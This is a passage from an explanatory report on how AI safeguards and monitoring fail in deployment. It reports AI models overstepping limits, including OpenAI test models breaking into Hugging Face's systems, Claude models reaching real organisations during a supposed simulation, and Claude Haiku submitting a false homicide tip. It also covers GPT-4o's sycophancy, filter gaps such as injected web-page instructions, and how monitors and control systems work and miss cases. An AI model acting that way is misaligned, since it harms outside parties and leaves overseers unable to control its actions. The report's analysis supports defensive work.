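| Tagging the Grok account | Paying subscribers only | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
| "Edit image" button on X | Open to free users | Still open to free users on January 15 |
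| Grok tab on X | Not covered by the new paywall | Bikini and underwear images of real people blocked where illegal |
| Grok's own website and app | Open to free users | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and told it that the people pictured had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Reuters story in the Irish Examiner, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between January 14 and 16, and for 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. By then, Grok's public account was producing fewer of these images.

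The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance, and the two sets of prompts may have differed. The difference between Grok and other companies' products is much clearer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all of the identical or nearly identical prompts that Reuters gave them. Grok produced no sexualised image of the person for 24 prompts, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the others, it gave no reply, returned a generic error or produced pictures of somebody else.

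Some of the variation had a stated reason. Blocking images only where they are illegal follows each country's law, although it leaves people elsewhere unprotected. Starting with the Grok account made some sense in an emergency, because its pictures appeared in public posts and could spread immediately. But neither reason explains why free users could still edit a stranger's photograph with a button on the same website. If all these routes used the same image generator, a check at the generator would have covered them all.

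Grok was also missing from the yearly risk assessments that European law requires of very large platforms such as X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and argues that X should have assessed Grok either as part of its own service or as a related system. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

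Staffing may have contributed. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. A team that small would struggle to check every route after each change. Vergnolle's own explanation is that the company removed safeguards or never built them because it valued speed and edginess.

British law was uneven too. Ofcom, the country's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. But according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate Grok's separate service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act did not cover that kind of generation. X's announcement had left out the same service.

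## How do updates and configuration errors weaken safeguards?

A company that enforces its policy correctly in every application can still lose that protection with its next update. Classifiers, thresholds and monitors depend on the model, software and features around them, so a change to any of those surrounding parts can weaken a safeguard even if the safeguard itself stays the same.

### Why a safeguard depends on the system around it

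Activation probes depend most directly on the model, because they read its internal numbers, which represent different things in a new model. An old probe would still produce a score without an error message, but the score would mean little. Developers therefore have to train and test a new probe for each new model.

A classifier that reads text can work with any model, but its threshold may no longer fit when the model changes. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 0.05% of harmless answers and 95% of harmful ones. A new model writes more technical answers, which raises every score by half a standard deviation. The false positive rate rises to 0.26%. At a billion conversations a day, wrong flags would increase from 500,000 to about 2.6 million, and the operator would notice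 within hours.

A downward shift in scores is more dangerous. If the new model writes more plainly and every score falls by the same amount, the false positive rate drops to 0.0075% and recall drops to 87%. With 10,000 harmful conversations a day, the filter now misses about 1,260 instead of 500. Yet the change looks like an improvement, because the number of flags falls by more than four-fifths.

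New features can open paths that no filter covers. If the hardware retailer lets its assistant read web pages, instructions hidden in a page can reach the model without passing through the input check, which screens only the customer's message. A memory feature lets someone spread a harmful request over several conversations, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time never processes the whole request. OpenAI describes a similar problem with models that work alone for hours or days, where checking individual actions no longer reveals the purpose of the whole sequence.

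The instructions around a model can act as a safeguard. OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the model did this less than 1% as often with the system prompt and software of the Codex programming tool as with the simpler prompts used for research models. An engineer who shortened such a system prompt to save tokens could accidentally remove much of that protection.

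### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days.

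OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, the model learns to write answers that score well on a weighted mix of such signals, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

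Suppose someone announces a reckless plan, and the model can answer candidly or with flattery. The scores and weights here are invented.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total at 90% and 10% | Total at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Neither answer's score on either signal has changed, but giving more weight to user ratings means the flattering answer now earns the higher reward. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment.

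The update had generally done well in the company's offline evaluations. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their behaviour with that of other users. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped cause the problem, so people who enjoyed the flattery would have raised the model's score.

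Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed good test results against a few people's doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

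OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. The commitment to act on testers' impressions is the hardest to apply, because testers may also have vague doubts about models that turn out to be fine. OpenAI does not disclose how often this happens, but if it happens with most releases, blocking each of them would stop most updates.

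### Faults that made Claude worse

Anthropic's Claude had two sets of faults over the next year and a half. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers the first, in August and September 2025. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the second, in March and April 2026, which affected the company's programming tool and related products.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Why Anthropic did not catch it sooner |
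|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to servers set up for very long ones | August 5, 2025 | From September 4 | It began with 0.8% of requests to one model |
| Wrong characters in answers | August 25 | September 2 | It affected some answers on one kind of chip |
| Best next word sometimes dropped | August 25–26 | September 4–12 | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Tests had shown only a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted |
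| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | March 26 | April 10 | It needed a session that had been idle for an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | The first set of tests was too narrow |

Anthropic reported that the faults made answers worse, but did not report that safety filters failed. The faults are still useful evidence about safeguards, because a filter that stopped working on 0.8% of requests would be at least as hard to notice.

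Mixing good and bad answers hid the 2025 routing error. Suppose users normally complain about 1% of answers, but about 5% of those from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises only to 1.03%. Detecting that increase would take about 1.5 million answers from before the error began and as many from after. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. At that level, complaints would reach 1.64%, and 5,000 answers from each period would be enough. If engineers compared the right and wrong servers directly, they would need only 280 answers from each.

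The best way to find a small fault is to split the data by server, chip, software version and product. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, and the problems differed between them. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. But someone has to choose the right split, and checking many splits produces more false alarms.

Users complained early, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation. Willison points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. The complaints also contradicted each other because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Privacy rules also limited engineers'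 access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

Anthropic's standard defences also failed to catch the faults. The company released changes to small "canary" groups first and ran benchmarks and safety tests, but Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its scores barely fell. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

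One of the faults surfaced when engineers removed an old workaround. They had added it in December 2024 because Claude's software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the program and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient. Removing an old patch needs as much testing as adding a feature, because the patch can protect a system in ways its owners no longer know about.

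After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous evaluation on live production systems. The 2026 faults still got through, partly because they were in the product around the model. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two internal experiments had made it hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. When Anthropic later had models review the faulty code with full context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

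The word limits show that an adjustment for one model can harm another. Anthropic wrote them because Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, and it found no loss of quality in several weeks of testing. But the limits also applied to older models. When engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing the prompt's lines one at a time, they found that the limits caused a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

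Anthropic now runs broad tests on every model for each change to Claude Code's system prompt, and restricts adjustments meant for one model to that model. More of its staff will use the same version as customers. Changes that might reduce quality will go out gradually, after a waiting period in which problems can appear. By then the company had lost some trust because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions, and users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

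### The model that OpenAI was not monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's safeguards failed mainly because they did not cover the model that did most of the harm, a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI (2026) deliberately disabled the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks, so that the test could measure the models' full ability. The models also ran without Codex's protective system prompt or its "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. Isolation and monitoring were therefore more important.

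But OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring did not cover every run that used tools. The company had concentrated it on the work it considered riskiest, which was the internal use and main training runs of its most capable models. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's choice of what to monitor thus depended on a prediction of the abilities that the test was supposed to measure.

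Coverage figures can hide a gap like this. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents was outside its monitoring. That is excellent coverage of coding agents, but the figure doesn't include research runs. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk process to models released externally but only in some cases to internal ones.

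There were warnings from other systems, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team observes agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Another alert leads staff to take a compromised internal service offline |
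| July 7 | Tests of hacking ability resume after repairs |
| July 11–13 | The models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, then the public |

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The page would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and nobody stopped it after the June alert.

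OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting that work resume, and many runs were still waiting in mid-August. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause in AI development over safety.

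OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that tracks all research jobs that run a model and can stop any of them. When a monitor finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the software blocks the job's next request to the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, all the jobs it controls stop.

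A system that "fails closed" stops jobs when its safety check is unavailable, while one that "fails open" lets them continue without the check. If a control system works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about nine hours a year. Losing nine hours is acceptable for research. At the same reliability, a public chatbot with a billion conversations a day would lose about 365 million conversations a year by failing closed, or leave the same number unchecked by failing open. An operator could avoid both outcomes by switching to a simpler backup filter during outages.

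### Safer releases and their cost in delay

The table estimates what five common release practices would have caught in these cases. The delays are rough and depend on the change.

| Practice | GPT-4o | Claude | Hugging Face | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Sycophancy, if a test measured it | Wrong characters, but probably not misrouting | Unusual activity, without stopping it | Days to a month |
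| Gradual rollout | Fewer users exposed, if someone measured sycophancy | Little, since canary groups missed the 2025 faults | Nothing, since there was no release | Days to weeks |
| Automatic rollback | Nothing, since user ratings were good | Wrong characters | Nothing | Almost none |
| Tests that can block a release | Sycophancy, with the right test | The word limits, with broader tests | The risky run, if the rule covered research | Hours to weeks |
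| Checks that safeguards are on | Nothing | Misrouting, if checks covered every server group | The missing monitor | Minutes |

Shadow deployment suits new filters, as in Anthropic's month-long trial of its probe-led cascade. For a whole model, it roughly doubles the computation needed for the traffic involved, because both versions have to answer. It also misses faults that arise only when the new version serves live traffic, such as the routing error.

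Gradual rollout limits how many people a bad release can reach. If OpenAI had held the GPT-4o update at 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have received it instead of 500 million. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and drawn the wrong conclusion, so a slower release would also have needed a better measurement. Claude's routing error resembled an accidental slow rollout. It stayed at a low level for 24 days, and Anthropic identified it only after it had spread.

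How long each rollout stage should last depends on the failure the operator is trying to detect. If a stage receives 1% of a billion daily conversations, an operator could detect a rise in a filter's flag rate from 0.05% to 0.06% in about two hours. Detecting that a one-in-100-million failure had become twice as common would take around eight months, which is too long for any practical rollout.

Automatic rollback avoids waiting for people to decide, but it needs a reliable trigger. If a system checks 100 measurements every hour and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly reverse about two releases a day. The operator can reduce false alarms by requiring an alarm to persist for several hours, but real faults will then last longer. The model and its safeguards must also be rolled back together, because a probe built for the new model would produce meaningless scores on the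 old one.

Blocking tests can catch the problems they measure, but running them longer doesn't make up for a missing test. Anthropic tested its word limits for weeks without a useful result, then found the damage with a broader set of tests. For research models, the test has to come before the risky run rather than before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) run can continue.

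Checking that a safeguard is on takes the least effort of these practices and is the most relevant to the Hugging Face incident. Software can block a run from starting unless a monitor is connected. Some tests need certain filters off, so the operator needs a list of approved exceptions, each with an expiry date and a substitute protection. For live products, the operator can regularly send a harmless test message that the filter should always flag. The operator knows the right result in advance, so any message the filter misses reveals a failure. If the filter is failing on 0.8% of requests, about 375 test messages have a 95% chance of revealing it. OpenAI is adding automated tests of this kind to its research systems.

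OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so an extra week of testing for each would have added five weeks of delay. That seems acceptable if it prevents another failure like the one in April 2025. Urgent repairs are different, because a filter update that blocks a newly discovered attack protects nobody until it is released. If it spent two days at each of four release stages, attackers could keep using the method against some users for about a week. An operator can release such a repair quickly and watch closely for false positives, since users can retry a wrongly blocked request but cannot undo a successful attack.

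## How do operators find harm that their filters miss?

When a filter misses a harmful conversation, the operator gets no alert. The conversation may involve a kind of abuse that nobody wrote a rule for, or a known kind in a new form. Operators look for these cases by reading samples of traffic, collecting user reports, comparing accounts and grouping conversations by topic.

### Samples, reports and accounts

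A random sample can reveal any kind of harm, because every conversation is equally likely to be selected. Operators also use random samples to estimate recall. But if one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has only a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one.

A targeted sample draws from traffic where harm is more likely, such as conversations that use a newly released feature or that two classifiers label differently. If one in 200 conversations in such a group is harmful, an operator who reads 1,000 of them has a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation. But the operator has to guess which group to sample, so it makes sense to reserve some reading time for random samples.

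With user reports, operators don't have to guess what to look for, because the reports come from people who have already seen a problem. They work fairly well for insulting or dangerous answers but poorly for deliberate misuse. A fraudster will not report a model for helping, and the victim usually cannot tell which model wrote the fraudulent email. The people who send reports are also not representative of all users. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, quote a practitioner who expects most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

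Comparing accounts can reveal abuse that no single message shows. One request for ten search keywords about garden sheds is harmless, but if 2,000 accounts opened in the same week all make that request with the same wording, they probably belong to one spammer. The operator can also add up weak signals within an account. If 2% of an ordinary account's messages get a slightly raised risk score, an account where 40% do is worth reviewing, even if no message crossed the filter's threshold.

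Both patterns have innocent explanations. Thirty pupils doing the same homework send nearly identical prompts within an hour, and a crime novelist may ask about poisons every day. A person therefore has to investigate before the operator acts on the accounts.

### How Clio groups conversations

Operators need some idea of what a pattern looks like before they can search for it. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find patterns that nobody had thought to search for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the tool turns a large sample of conversations into a map of topics.

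1. **Summarise.** A small Claude model describes each conversation. Software also records simple attributes, such as the number of turns. The instructions, which *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reprints, ask for at most two sentences, with no names or other identifying details. They also tell the model to be specific about potentially harmful requests.
2. **Group.** Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
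3. **Describe.** A larger Claude model reads some of the summaries in each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
4. **Remove private detail.** Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
5. **Arrange and read.** Claude sorts the clusters into broader categories. Analysts explore them on a map, which they can colour by attributes such as language or safety score, and look for anything suspicious.

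The fourth step protects privacy in research on how people use Claude, but it would also hide a small group of abusers. Anthropic therefore skips it in safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff link clusters to individual accounts. Designated reviewers can then read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. The company does not automatically punish anyone based on a cluster alone.

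Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the Clio system found a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam, though none of the individual conversations broke the company's rules. Clio also grouped accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. Some of these prompts varied too much for a search for identical text to find them, but their summaries had similar meanings.

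Anthropic also combines clustering with targeted samples. When it released a Claude model that could operate a computer, staff clustered conversations in which the model did so. Before the 2024 US elections, they had Claude select conversations about politics and voting, then reviewed the clusters. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

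### Clio's accuracy and cost

Anthropic tested Clio by having people check its work, and by running it on synthetic conversations whose topics were already known.

| Check | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary was accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster title was accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Synthetic conversation ended up in the right category | 94% | 84% |

People read only 100 conversations of each kind for the first row, so chance could explain the difference. The last row comes from about 19,500 synthetic conversations of each kind, in 15 languages. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score on concerning topics partly to overlapping categories and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or discussing such material. Because Claude generated the test conversations, real ones may well be harder to sort. The test also cannot measure how many spam networks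 Clio overlooks.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries. At that rate, analysing a billion conversations a day would cost about $490,000 a day, and analysing a daily sample of a million would cost about $490. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens, so long agent sessions would cost far more.

Sampling makes Clio cheap to run but poor at finding rare harm. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of a million contains about ten harmful ones. The cost estimate assumes clusters of 100 conversations, so even if all ten fell into one cluster, the other 90 would be harmless and the cluster's title would probably describe those. If the ten concerned different subjects, they would be spread across several clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme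 misuse and cannot prove that a kind of abuse is absent.

Clio can also show where existing filters fail. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that its safety classifiers flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. However, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

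These comparisons treat Claude's rating as correct. The ratings matched people's judgments well on 200 conversations, but the comparisons would miss a kind of harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got harmful help, because the model may have refused.

Anthropic renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights in August 2026, after a trial in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The outside researchers could see only the final categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic (2026) reports that a badly worded question could lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to notice because nobody could read the original conversations. Some questions that worked on the public WildChat conversations failed on real Claude traffic.

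Several of the resulting categories described breaches of Anthropic's rules, and the company passed these to its Safeguards team. Anthropic altered or removed categories that explained how people had evaded its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study.

### What practitioners say they lack

Most organisations that deploy AI have no tool like Clio. The report by Rao and colleagues comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, and covers a much wider range of monitoring. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium, and it collected 87 papers. Reviewers sorted remarks from the workshops and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

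| Category | Question | One of the problems raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Operators often lack correct answers to compare its outputs with |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Operators know little about who their users are and what they want |
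| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Many organisations do not look for some breaches of their own terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not appear in any one incident |

The report highlights repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor, though it does not rank individual problems by how often people raised them. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after detecting an anomaly. The human factors category has the longest list of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have paid too little attention to how people use these systems. For example, an answer that is safe for a doctor may be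 unsafe for a child, and the operator may not know which of them is asking.

Other problems affected every category. Suppliers add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them. Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are scarce, and companies have little incentive to publish embarrassing incidents. One participant observed that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage, which would leave out most small or private harms. Participants also disagreed about, or did not know, who should do the monitoring and who should fix any problems found.

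The workshops are good evidence of what practitioners feel they lack, but they cannot show which gap causes the most harm. The remarks come from notes rather than recordings, and the centre chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops. The search for papers ended in June 2025, before companies carried out their large reviews of agent sessions in 2026.

### Traffic that operators cannot review

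Even with good tools, operators cannot review everything, because some customers' contracts forbid them to keep the data. Anthropic's safety investigations with Clio include some of the traffic from companies that buy access directly from Anthropic, but exclude trusted organisations with these "zero retention" agreements. A filter can still check those organisations' messages without storing them. But when Anthropic discovers a new kind of abuse, it cannot search their past conversations for earlier cases.

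Privacy law also limits monitoring and data sharing. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Operators will therefore find it hard to justify storing everything in case it becomes useful later. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

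When a cloud provider resells a model, the developer may see little or none of the traffic. Microsoft does the monitoring on Azure, and some customers can have it turned off. A spammer who splits 3,000 accounts equally among a developer and two cloud providers would look like three spammers with 1,000 accounts each, unless the companies compare records.

Developers of open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, have no traffic to review and cannot recall a model after discovering abuse. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can monitor its own service, but a determined abuser can avoid that company. Developers therefore have to rely on public reports and whatever harmful material appears online.

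There are good reasons to accept some of these limits. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes, and hospitals and law firms must keep their patients' and clients' records confidential. Criminals can steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them. A tool that finds spammers could also find a government's critics. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such tools could threaten civil liberties, and they designed Clio without analysis by location. Strict monitoring may also reduce what developers can see, because a hospital that cannot get a zero-retention contract may instead run an open-weight model, which the developer cannot monitor at all.

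The risk of zero retention depends on which customers get it. A hospital that the developer knows by name, and that has its own staff to handle misuse, poses much less risk than an anonymous account. It therefore seems reasonable to limit zero retention to vetted customers, as long as real-time filters keep running and the customer investigates its own incidents.

Summaries let operators study usage without reading every conversation, but they don't fully protect privacy. *Urania* (2025) describes Clio's privacy measures as heuristic, meaning they rely on sensible rules and tests without a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from such a system's output. *Urania* proposes an alternative based on differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness so that including or leaving out one person's data barely changes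 the results. This suits research on common uses better than safety investigations, where one person's data may be what the investigators are looking for.

### Reviewing an agent's whole session

Harm is harder to find by reading single messages when the AI is working as an agent. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a slow website. The agent reads a settings file, uses a password it finds there to open the customer database, exports a table and uploads it to an outside server. A web engineer might have a good reason for any one of these steps. An operator has to read the whole session to see that the agent sent customer data to a server nobody had asked it to use.

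Checking each action separately also produces too many false alarms, because even a small error rate adds up over hundreds of actions. A reviewer who has the original task and the full list of actions can dismiss most of these false alarms. But sessions can be very long, and the reviewer can easily miss a few harmful steps among hundreds of routine ones.

In 2026 OpenAI reported on an automated system that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions and refers serious cases to staff. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by deliberate tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. None reached the highest severity level. The system caught every case that employees had reported, and others that they had not. This is encouraging, but employees probably report the most obvious cases, so it is weak evidence that the system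 catches subtle ones. The system also reviewed actions after they had happened, so it could not prevent them.

Anthropic's experience shows how a review can miss serious cases by searching the wrong sessions. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23, 2026. It searched about 141,000 in which it believed a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, the earliest from April.

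That selection left out some tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these tests in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. The first stage scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

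Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors tests as they run, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the site's form and indicated it might have information about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

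The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic notified them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). That was 81 days after it was submitted. Police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one of their complaints was the months without notice.

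The usual sources of warning were of little use here. There was no customer to complain, and the police did not know they had received anything. A single form is too small a pattern for clustering to find, and a filter for cyberattacks is not designed to block an ordinary web form. The session was Anthropic's own, so privacy does not explain the delay. If a customer's agent had done the same under a contract that deleted records after 30 days, the record of the session would have been deleted 51 days before the police heard about it.

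Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the impact of the known cases as minimal. The impact in Philadelphia was minimal because the website's spam filter blocked the tip. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone told them to stop.

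Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. A check for unexpected internet access would probably not have helped, because this task required visiting websites. A more direct safeguard would let an agent read pages freely but hold any form it tries to submit until software has checked the site against an approved list. Agents submit forms far less often than they read pages, so a person could review the forms bound for sites that aren't on the list and would easily recognise a murder tip.

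## What happens after something is flagged?

An employee who finds a murder tip waiting for approval only has to decline it. For most flags, the operator has more options, from softening an answer to calling the police. The table lists them roughly in order of severity.

| Response | Cost of a mistake | Certainty needed | Time available | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softer answer | A less useful reply | Low | Under a second | Software |
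| Block | A lost answer, or an agent's unfinished task | Moderate | Under a second | Software |
| Warning | An offended user, or an abuser who learns to be careful | Moderate | Hours | Software or a reviewer |
| Suspension | A lost account, or a whole application offline | High | Minutes to days | Software in plain cases, otherwise a person |
| Report to authorities | A police visit, a search or an arrest | Disputed | Hours, if the danger is near | Trained staff |
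| Stopping a system | Lost work, or an outage for every user | Low for a research job, high for a public product | Seconds to minutes | Software or an on-call engineer |

How certain an operator needs to be before acting depends more on whether they can undo the response than on how drastic it looks. Engineers can restart a research job an hour later, so a weak suspicion is enough to stop it. Nobody can undo an arrest, so a response that could lead to one requires more certainty.

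Even the mildest responses can do some good. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes answering neutral questions about violence while leaving out operational detail. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that in November the company added messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

Suspending an account protects the service better than it protects the public. A dangerous person loses access to the tool, but the operator then learns nothing more about that person's plans, and nobody else knows there is a threat to look for.

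### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user's account without telling the police. Eight months later, on February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Over several days in June 2025, a woman later suspected in a Canadian shooting described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts might signal real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

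OpenAI's rule at the time required a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified planning that met this standard. It is hard to establish that a risk is both credible and imminent from a chat alone, because someone can write alarming messages about shootings for days without mentioning a place or a date.

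The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because she opened a second account that OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company found the account only after her name became public.

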